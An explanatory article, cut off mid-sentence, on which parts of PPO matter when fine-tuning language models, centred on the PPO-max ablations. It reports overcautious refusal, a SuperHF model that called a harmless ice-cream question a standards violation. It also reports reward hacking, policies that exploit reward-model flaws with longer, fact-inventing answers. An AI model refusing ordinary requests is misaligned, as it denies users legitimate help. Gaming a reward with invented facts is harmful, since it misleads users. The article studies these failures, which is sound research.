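# Which parts of PPO matter when fine-tuning language models: the ablation studies

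## PPO on a language model and the parts that can be removed

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it trains a system on scores for the system's own behaviour, without correct examples to copy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Another OpenAI team, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), used it to fine-tune a language model on human judgments of the model's text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. After ChatGPT made that kind of training famous, many developers who tried to reproduce it began with PPO.

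PPO raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of choices that turned out worse. Its other parts are a mechanism that discourages large updates, a second neural network that predicts scores, a formula that mixes those predictions with observed rewards, and some smaller additions for stability. Most of these parts come from work on controllers that start with random behaviour, whereas a pretrained language model already produces fluent text. Since 2023, researchers have used ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a method and keep the rest fixed, to test which parts still help when training starts from such a model.

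### One round of training

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training from human feedback into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use PPO to optimize the language model against those scores. Training for mathematics and code often needs no reward model, because a program can check whether the final answer is correct or the tests pass. Researchers call the result of such a check a verifiable reward.

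In each round, the language model generates a response to each prompt in a batch, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The reward model then scores the complete response. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler alternatives to PPO, assigns this score to the end-of-sequence token, which closes the response, and gives earlier tokens no score of their own.

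Every token does carry a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $s_t$ the prompt $x$ plus the tokens before $y_t$, $R(x,y)$ the score of the whole response, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the policy gave a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, then at $\beta = 0.05$, a value from the PPO runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The penalty is negative for a token that is less probable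 under the policy than under the reference model, which slightly raises the reward, but its average over the policy's own samples is never negative.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the reward did not measure. They also said it acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping token choices spread out. This is because the penalty splits into two terms. The first, $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{old}}$, is on average $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, and the second, $+\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, favours text that the reference model finds likely. An experimenter who deletes PPO's explicit entropy bonus but keeps the KL penalty therefore removes only part of the pressure toward varied output.

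The trainer next turns the rewards into an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better the token was than expected. It then takes gradient steps that raise or lower token probabilities accordingly. PPO usually takes several such steps on the same batch before it discards the responses and generates new ones. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps on each batch of 512 or 1,024 responses. From the second step on, the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the policy. PPO's importance ratio and clipping exist because of that mismatch.

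Standard PPO holds four networks in memory during training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and the critic (also called the value model), which predicts the final reward from a partial response. The reference and reward models stay frozen. Training updates the policy and the critic, so those two also need memory for gradients and optimizer state. If each network has 7 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes. Much of the interest in removing the critic comes from this memory use. Some implementations save memory by making the policy and the critic two output heads on one shared network, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes as common.

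### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

The importance ratio is the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability under the policy that generated it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

It reweights old samples so that they estimate what the current policy would produce. Multiplying it by the advantage $\hat A_t$ and maximizing the product would permit very large updates, because the product keeps growing as the ratio grows. Schulman and colleagues replaced the product with

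$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, so that the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Take a token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. With an advantage of 0.5 the unclipped term is 0.65 and the clipped term 0.60. The minimum is 0.60, a constant, so the gradient is zero and the token gets no further push. With an advantage of −0.5 the terms are −0.65 and −0.60, the minimum is the unclipped −0.65, and the gradient still pulls the probability back down. Clipping thus switches off learning only where the policy has already moved in the desired direction and gone past the edge of the band.

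The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the objective's incentive to move the probability ratio outside the clipping range, but doesn't limit the ratio itself. All tokens share the same network weights, so a gradient step on one token can move another token's ratio well outside that range.

At the first gradient step on a batch, the two policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and the gradient of the clipped objective is the plain policy gradient, $\hat A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. Clipping therefore never takes effect if training takes only one step per batch. Lambert reports that practice varies: Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training language models, used four update passes per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but one for its 405-billion-parameter model, while the reasoning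 recipe DAPO took 16 steps. An ablation of clipping is hard to interpret unless it reports the number of updates per batch.

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping discourages large changes from the policy of a few gradient steps ago, while the KL penalty discourages drift from a model that stays fixed. Even with clipping, many small steps can take the policy far from where it began.

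### The critic and value clipping

The critic supplies the "expected" in "better than expected". It outputs a prediction $V(s_t)$ at every token position, and a squared-error loss trains it toward a target $\hat G_t$, which is the return actually observed or an estimate of it:

$$L^{\text{VF}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - \hat G_t\big)^2$$

The return is the sum of rewards from token $t$ onward, including the KL penalties. In other fields the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks distant rewards, but language model trainers set it to 1, so a reward at the end of a response counts in full at the beginning. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* initialized the critic from the reward model, which already scores text, but only complete responses.

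Value clipping limits how far the critic's prediction may usefully move during one round. If $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction at the time of generation, the loss becomes

$$L^{\text{VF}}_{\text{clipped}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big(\big(V - \hat G_t\big)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon_v) - \hat G_t\big)^2\Big)$$

With an old prediction of 0.5, a target of 1 and $\epsilon_v = 0.2$, the critic learns normally until its prediction reaches 0.7. Beyond that point the clipped term is larger, so the loss stops changing and the gradient is zero. Value clipping is meant to prevent large updates to the critic, as policy clipping does for the policy, but it also means that a badly wrong critic can be corrected only in small steps. The combined objective in the 2017 paper uses an ordinary squared error instead, and Lambert marks value clipping as optional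 in his reference code.

### Generalized advantage estimation

A trainer can estimate an advantage from the observed return or from the critic's own later predictions. Using later predictions in place of rewards actually observed goes by the name of bootstrapping. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blends the two. It starts from the one-step error of the critic,

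$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is the change in the prediction over one token plus any reward that the token brought. The advantage is a decaying sum of these errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent backward rule $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$, with the value after the final token set to zero. A program computes the advantages in one pass from the last token to the first.

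As an example, suppose a response has three tokens, a terminal reward of 1, no KL penalty and a discount of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third. The one-step errors are then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the backward rule gives an advantage of 0.2 for the last token, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 for the middle one and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 for the first.

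| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One-step error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the observed return minus the prediction at that token, giving 1 − 0.5, 1 − 0.6 and 1 − 0.8. The critic then serves only as a baseline. Suppose the critic mistakenly predicts 0.9 instead of 0.6 before the second token. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantages become (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), so the first token's advantage doesn't change. At $\lambda = 0$ they become (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), and the first token's advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.4 only because the critic misjudged the next position.

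A poor baseline is much less harmful than a poor bootstrap, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled token contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The 2015 paper finds that $\lambda = 1$ adds no bias however inaccurate the critic is, but it makes the advantages noisier, since each one reflects everything that happened later in the response. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 reduce the noise but introduce bias to the extent that the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues considered bias the more serious defect because even unlimited data does not remove it. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. Removing the critic in an experiment takes away a baseline and, if $\lambda$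 was 0.95, also a source of bias.

### Advantage whitening and the entropy bonus

Advantage whitening, or advantage normalization, rescales the advantages to mean zero and standard deviation one:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \text{mean}(\hat A)}{\text{std}(\hat A)}$$

Normalizing the advantages keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the reward changes between reward models or over the course of training. It also makes each advantage relative to the batch mean, which can change its sign. If the three tokens in the example at $\lambda = 1$ were the whole batch, normalization would turn (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) into roughly (1.07, 0.27, −1.34). The last token would then have a negative advantage, and training would lower its probability even though the response earned full reward. In a real batch, the mean is taken over many thousands of tokens and the effect on any single response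 is milder, but it still matters which tokens or responses share a mean and standard deviation.

The entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy at each position to the objective:

$$S(s_t) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. The bonus favours the even split, so that the policy continues to try alternatives and does not settle early on one phrasing. With it, the full quantity that PPO maximizes is

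$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\text{VF}} + c_2 S\right]$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weight of the critic loss and of the bonus. The bonus was optional from the beginning: Schulman and colleagues left it out when they compared versions of their own objective on simulated robots.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO as reductions of PPO

Three simpler algorithms appear throughout the ablation literature, and the easiest way to define them is by what they delete.

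REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) is the plain policy gradient. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward minus a baseline, $(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The baseline can be as simple as the average reward of the batch. PPO becomes REINFORCE when the importance ratio, clipping and the critic are removed, along with the critic's loss, value clipping and GAE. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so REINFORCE does not estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

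RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, specifies the baseline. The policy generates $K$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

RLOO leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline, which keeps the gradient unbiased. It doesn't keep a critic in memory, but it requires several responses per prompt.

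GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. It deletes the critic and keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. In place of the critic it uses the average reward of a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and it divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose one response out of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO assigns an advantage of 1 to the correct response and −0.33 to each of the others, while GRPO assigns 1.73 and −0.58. These advantages differ only in scale. Lambert shows that, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, RLOO's advantages are always $G/(G-1)$ times GRPO's, where $G$ is the number of responses per prompt. If all four responses get the same reward, both methods assign them zero advantage and the prompt contributes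 nothing.

| Part of PPO | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio and clipping | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |
| Critic, critic loss, value clipping, GAE | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Baseline | For example, batch average | Average of the other responses to the prompt | Average of the group |
| Division by standard deviation | No | No | Yes, within the group |
| Usual place of the KL penalty | In the reward | In the reward | Separate term in the loss |

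These are the standard forms, but actual code mixes them. A trainer can combine RLOO's advantage with PPO's clipping, or whiten REINFORCE's advantages over the batch, so the results two papers report for "REINFORCE" may come from rather different programs.

### Four experiments under one name

*AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning ablations, describes the aim of an ablation as attributing a method's performance to its major components. An ablation in the benchmark can remove, replace or add a part. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so six parts that can each be on or off make 64. *AblateCell* (2026), which automates ablations for biology software, treats this growth as the central difficulty. Testing each combination on a language model takes an expensive training run, so researchers test only a few. What they can conclude depends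 on which combinations they test, and four quite different ways of choosing them are all called ablation.

The simplest ablation removes one part from the standard algorithm. Schulman and colleagues did this with clipping in 2017, training on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while using neither clipping nor a penalty on policy change averaged −0.39. This is good evidence that clipping mattered in that setting, but much of the gap came from one task, a running robot called half cheetah, on which the unclipped version did far worse than random. The team also searched over clipping ranges and penalty strengths while holding the other settings constant, so the experiment doesn't show how an unclipped version would have done with a smaller learning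 rate or fewer steps per batch. Removing one part measures its effect only at one configuration, which normally suits the version that still has the part. Engstrom and Andrychowicz, each with colleagues, later ran much larger ablations on similar control tasks.

Researchers who propose a new recipe often add parts cumulatively instead. They score the baseline, then the baseline plus A, then the baseline plus A and B. The increments sum to the total gain, but the size of each depends on the order in which the parts were added. Suppose A and B fix the same problem. The baseline scores 40, either part alone raises it to 46, and both together raise it to 47. Whichever part is added first is credited with six points and the other with one. A cumulative table can show that the whole sequence worked and that each part helped when added to the earlier ones, but it cannot rank the parts.

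Removing one part from a finished recipe runs into the same interaction. In the imaginary case, removing either A or B alone lowers the score by one point, so both look dispensable, although removing both lowers it by seven. When parts depend on each other, removing one disables the other, so each appears to account for the whole gain. This design does show whether a practitioner who already uses the recipe can safely drop a part, but it may not show which part matters most. *YouRA* (2026), a paper on an automated research agent, reports the effect of removing each of four components, tested over 30 matched combinations of model and task. Every removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but no two components differed reliably in the size of the drop. Many PPO studies rank parts using fewer runs.

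Replacing the whole algorithm, say PPO with RLOO, helps most practitioners decide which program to run on their budget, but of the four it is the least useful for explaining why one works better. The swap removes the critic, GAE, the importance ratio and clipping together, assigns credit to whole responses instead of single tokens, and usually changes how many responses the policy generates per prompt. The outcome also depends on how much effort went into tuning each side, and PPO has more settings to get wrong. If RLOO wins, the reason could be a poorly trained critic, a $\lambda$ that gave the critic's estimates too much weight, or too many PPO steps on each batch. Telling these apart takes further runs that change one part at a time.

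## PPO-max and the tests behind it on a 7B chat model

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, published in July 2023 by Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance, was an early attempt to work out which parts of PPO a chat model needs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The researchers tested about a dozen parts and settings, then combined the versions that trained most steadily into a recipe called PPO-max. They identified constraints on the policy, meaning anything that keeps it close to the model it started from, as the key factor.

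The team reported that runs failed often, and that failures on large models were so expensive that many researchers avoided reinforcement learning altogether. They therefore prioritized stable training over the best possible final model, while acknowledging that stability does not guarantee better results.

### The training setup

The tests started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with extra pretraining on Chinese text. The team gave it two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, on one million instruction examples. The policy and the reference model both began as copies of this fine-tuned model. For the reward model, the team hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs of Chinese responses, 31,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. The critic began as a copy of the reward model.

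The reinforcement learning prompts were 20,000 helpful queries, which are ordinary requests, and 8,000 harmless queries, which test whether the model responds safely to dangerous or offensive requests. The policy generated responses in batches of 128, and each gradient step used 32 of them. One pass over a batch took four steps, enough for the importance ratio to move away from 1. Over the first 10% of training, the learning rate rose gradually to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic. The team set λ to 0.9 except when testing λ itself.

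Most of the comparisons ran on a random subset of the Chinese data, and the team stopped each run once they had seen enough to judge it. They published training curves for the variants but no table of test scores, and they mention neither random seeds nor repeated runs. Small differences between two curves could therefore be chance. The evidence is stronger when one run collapses and another trains steadily, although a single unlucky run could produce that too. Stopping runs early also makes the tests less informative, because the team found that many variants behave alike early in training and that problems appear late.

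### Pattern collapse

With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, but higher rewards did not correspond to better responses when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of the supervised model. Zheng and colleagues called this problem "pattern collapse", in which the policy settles into a few fixed patterns that the reward model overrates. On a sample of validation prompts, the distribution of rewards kept its shape while training was stable and later grew a long tail, so they argued that the best version of the policy comes before the collapse.

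The reward model had flaws that such a policy could exploit. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores conflicted most with the annotators' choices, it gave higher scores to notably longer responses. Many of these contained invented facts, and PPO makes invented detail more likely if it earns more reward. For a prompt asking who Zou Kai is, the annotators preferred a short answer that correctly described him as an Olympic champion gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model gave a much higher score to a longer answer with the wrong birth date and province.

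Other teams saw similar behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a supervised alternative to PPO, gives an example from its own method without a KL penalty. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards, and gave nearly the same reply to almost every adversarial prompt. Bai and colleagues partly fixed their problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, so a tighter constraint on the policy is not the only remedy.

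Neither the reward nor the loss revealed the collapse, so Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs to find measurements that did. They chose KL divergence from the reference model, perplexity and response length. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a policy that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 2. A collapsed policy had moved far from the reference model, wrote longer responses, and had lower perplexity because it assigned very high probability to its few patterns.

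These measurements are easy to collect, but they are only indirect signs that a policy is exploiting the reward model. Responses also get longer, for example, when a policy learns to answer more fully. For a more direct check, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were lower. A growing gap means that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model, although this check cannot detect errors that both models share.

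Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained that for small policy changes, reward grows in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square, so doubling the gain in reward would require four times the KL. Zheng and colleagues considered the relation weak for smaller models, so they could not use it to predict how far the policy should drift to reach a given reward.

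### Rescaling rewards, advantages and the value loss

The first group of tests changed the values passed from the reward model to the policy update. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting the mean. Engstrom and colleagues had found it important in control tasks, but in the chat runs, training followed the same pattern with and without it.

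Reward normalization and clipping is stricter. It subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and cuts off anything beyond a threshold $\delta$:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

Suppose the mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5. A response with a reward of 5 is two standard deviations above the mean, and with $\delta = 0.3$, one of the values in the tests, its reward becomes 0.3. If the rewards follow a bell curve, this threshold clips about three quarters of them, so most rewards show only whether a response is above or below average. A response that exploits a large error in the reward model then gets no more reward than one that exploits a small error. The policy still gains from exploiting small errors, which may be why clipping delayed the collapse without preventing it. At $\delta = 0.3$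 training looked stable for a while, but the warning measurements kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues expected longer training to end in collapse.

Looser clipping thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards in the second half of training. Since higher rewards had not meant better responses, the reward curves couldn't show which threshold was best. The team suggested combining loose clipping with some other constraint.

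Advantage normalization and clipping applies the same operation to the advantages, after GAE and within each training minibatch. Strictly clipping advantages had much the same effect as strictly clipping rewards, but the threshold was harder to choose, so Zheng and colleagues recommended normalizing and clipping the rewards instead.

In an appendix, they combined these operations with value clipping. Training converged with two combinations: reward scaling with value clipping, and normalization and clipping of both rewards and advantages without value clipping. Operations on the advantage conflicted with operations on the value function, and the team advised against mixing them. The experiment provides little evidence about value clipping alone, because the effect of value clipping depended on which other operations were used.

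### Constraints on the policy

The second group of tests limited the policy directly. The KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 gave the clearest result. The warning measurements, which had kept climbing under reward and advantage clipping, came back under control later in training, and the policy could train for longer. Zheng and colleagues reported that responses improved considerably while KL divergence from the original policy stayed close to zero. Each increase in the coefficient lowered both reward and drift from the original policy. Results fluctuated early in training at every setting.

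However, the choice of measurements favours the KL penalty, because KL divergence is one of the three warning signs and the penalty lowers it by design. A policy that learned nothing would look stable by these measurements, with zero KL and unchanged perplexity and response length. The curves are good evidence that the penalty controls drift, but showing that it also produces better responses would take human ratings of runs that differ only in the penalty.

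The baseline may also make the penalty seem a more important discovery than it was. Plain PPO appears to have run without it, since the team tested the penalty as an addition. Ziegler and colleagues had already used one in 2019, so part of the instability here comes from leaving out something language model trainers normally included.

Zheng and colleagues contrasted their result with Anthropic's, where a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 had seemed to make little difference. In the Anthropic paper, Bai and colleagues were more tentative, writing that the penalty's effect was likely very minor, and the penalty perhaps unnecessary, because KL typically stayed below 100. At that coefficient, a KL of 100 subtracts at most 0.1 points of reward. On their reward scale, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another has about a 52.5% chance of being preferred, so the penalty hardly affected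 what the policy learned. A coefficient of 0.05 would subtract 5 points for the same KL, and a 5-point lead corresponds to a 99.3% chance, so a penalty of that strength could be essential even though Anthropic's was negligible.

Model size may also explain some of the difference. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained policies of up to 52 billion parameters and found that smaller ones were generally harder to stabilize. They suggested that this was because text from small models differed from the reward models' training data, which came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models.

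Two other teams varied the penalty coefficient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, plotted human ratings against it. Removing the penalty gave poor results even though the policies also trained on pretraining text. *SuperHF* tested ten coefficients in its reinforcement learning baseline with all other settings fixed. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.84 at 0.05 and −1.85 at 0.2, and it fell slightly at higher coefficients. Low coefficients made training unstable, so a weaker penalty led to lower reward, the reverse of what the Fudan team saw.

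| Study | KL coefficient | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | Size of the penalty | Likely minor, perhaps unnecessary |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0 to 2 | Human ratings | Best around 0.01 to 0.02, poor at 0 and 2 |
| *SuperHF* | 0 to 0.4 | Reward | Best at 0.2, little gain at 0.05 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.05 and other values | Training curves | Critical for stability; weaker penalties gave higher reward and more drift |

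The best KL coefficients differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by ten. Normalizing and clipping the rewards also changes the relative strength of the penalty. For example, if rewards are capped at 0.3 and the coefficient is 0.05, a total KL of 6 cancels the largest possible reward. Removing the penalty entirely gave poor results in both experiments that tested it, one measured by human ratings and the other by reward.

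To test importance sampling, Zheng and colleagues kept the importance ratio but fixed its old policy to the reference model, which they compared to training from an infinitely large store of old responses. They expected serious harm, since the ratio would no longer correct for the policy that had generated the text, but saw only fluctuations late in training. When they combined the change with the KL penalty, the early fluctuations disappeared and training was steadier, but the final policy was worse. This is probably because PPO's clipping then works relative to the reference model, adding a second constraint that ties the policy to its starting point. That would explain both the stability and the weaker result.

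Changing the range of ordinary policy clipping had little effect, and clipping did not provide the stability that the KL penalty did. This is unsurprising, since clipping only restrains the policy relative to a recent version of the policy.

The team added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 to a configuration that already converged, and compared versions with and without a limit on the bonus. Without a suitable limit, the optimizer can keep raising the objective by spreading probability over more tokens, even if the text stops making sense. Training failed when they changed the limit by only 10%. Even with a setting that worked, they saw no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, and recommended the penalty instead. The KL penalty already rewards entropy to some degree, so a policy trained with it has less to gain from a separate bonus.

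Zheng and colleagues treated two further settings as secondary. Runs with different limits on the overall size of the gradient were hard to tell apart. For GAE, they compared predictions and advantages at different values of λ. The estimates varied less at λ = 0 than at λ = 1, but were numerically unstable in training. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9 elsewhere because most earlier implementations did, so their results give little reason to prefer it to 0.95 or 1.

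### Where the critic and the policy start

Because a reward model has learned to score only complete responses, Zheng and colleagues also tried starting the critic from the supervised model, with a randomly initialized output layer. Critics started from either model converged to similar results and differed only early in training. Lambert describes starting from the reward model as the standard choice, which InstructGPT established and Tülu 3 later reused, while other developers use a supervised model with a new output layer.

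Training the critic before the policy helped more. The team trained the critic alone until its prediction error approached zero before updating the policy. This made optimization more stable, and they recommended it as a replacement for gradually raising the learning rate. They reasoned that early updates otherwise mostly fix the critic, while the policy has no consistent direction.

The choice of λ = 0.9 makes this plausible. With a discount factor of 1, a reward at the end of the response has a weight of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, in the advantage of a token 50 positions earlier. That advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, so an untrained critic would make the updates arbitrary for most of a long response. At λ = 1, the same critic would add noise but no bias, and training it first might help much less.

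The reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full epoch of roughly 1,000, but PPO performed poorly when it started from the 200-step version. The team concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. Since the critic normally starts as a copy of the reward model, the poor performance could come from worse rewards, a worse critic or both.

The last test skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly to the pretrained model. The model's language ability deteriorated severely, and its responses earned lower rewards than those of the policy that started with supervised fine-tuning. The exact form of supervised fine-tuning seems to matter less. Ouyang and colleagues tried one and two epochs with different amounts of pretraining text mixed in, and found that these choices didn't affect PPO's performance much.

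Zheng and colleagues tested these starting points by changing PPO-max while keeping its other safeguards. The critic's starting point may matter more in a recipe without those safeguards.

### The recipe and its human ratings

PPO-max combines the following:

- rewards normalized with a running record of their mean and variance, then clipped
- a KL penalty in the reward
- a critic that starts from the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins
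- value clipping
- a limit on the overall size of the gradient
- a small store of past responses, so that updates use recent text
- an added next-token loss on pretraining text, which makes it a form of PPO-ptx

The recipe leaves out the entropy bonus. It trained stably for 10,000 steps, which is the best evidence for the combination as a whole.

PPO-max normalizes and clips rewards and also clips the value loss, although the appendix advised against mixing such operations and this pairing is not one of the two that converged there. The conflict in the appendix was between value clipping and operations on the advantage, so a recipe that leaves advantages alone might avoid it. The KL penalty might also stabilize a combination that fails without it. The published comparisons don't distinguish between these explanations or show whether value clipping helps PPO-max or is merely harmless.

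For the final evaluation, the team applied PPO-max to an English model as well as the Chinese one, and annotators compared the responses with those of the supervised models on held-out prompts. In English, they preferred the PPO-max response on 62% of harmless prompts and the supervised response on 5%. On helpful prompts, they preferred PPO-max 44% of the time and the supervised response 30%. If the remaining comparisons were ties, PPO-max won about 93% of the decided comparisons on harmless prompts and 59% on helpful ones. The Chinese model also improved on both kinds of prompt. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar, with more ties on harmless prompts and a larger improvement on helpful ones.

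These ratings show that reinforcement learning with PPO-max improved on supervised training alone, clearly for harmlessness and more modestly for helpfulness. The comparison is with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much any single part of PPO-max contributed. That would take a human comparison of PPO-max with the same recipe minus one part, such as the KL penalty or value clipping. It is also unclear whether the rated models used the pretraining loss. The team lists it as part of PPO-max, but treats PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models in a test on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and finds that PPO-ptx reduces the decline in language understanding.

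Zheng and colleagues also compared their models with ChatGPT on harmless prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. PPO-max training reduced the share of comparisons lost from 45% for the supervised model to 24% in English, and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. They described their models' alignment as comparable to ChatGPT's in the introduction, but acknowledged in the evaluation that the models still lagged behind.

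### Publication and later use

The team presented a workshop version, *Delve into PPO* (2023), at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and it reached the same conclusion about policy constraints. The work won the workshop's best paper award, according to the team's code repository, *MOSS RLHF* (2023). A second report, in January 2024, covered reward modelling, which the first report had described as setting the upper limit on what PPO can achieve.

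Later writers often cite PPO-max for its stability. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes it as a variant that makes PPO training more stable. Several of its ingredients also appear in common software, but they were in use before 2023, so their presence does not show that developers adopted the recipe. The training library Swift sets the KL coefficient to 0.05 and the value clipping range to 0.2 by default, and recommends supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on a base model. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's PPO trainer logs KL divergence from the reference model and an estimate of entropy, so users can watch for drift and falling diversity alongside the reward.

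Outside researchers can inspect the PPO-max code and use the English models the team released. Repeating the original component tests is harder because most of them started from the Chinese supervised model, which the team did not release.

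## Adding a pretraining or supervised loss to PPO updates

PPO on a reward model can make a language model worse at tasks the reward model does not score, such as translation or finding an answer in a passage. Ouyang and colleagues observed this when they trained InstructGPT and called it an "alignment tax", because training a model to follow instructions can weaken its other abilities. To counter this, they continued ordinary next-token training on pretraining text during PPO. They named the combination PPO-ptx, and Zheng and colleagues later listed the same loss as part of PPO-max.

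### The combined objective

PPO-ptx maximizes

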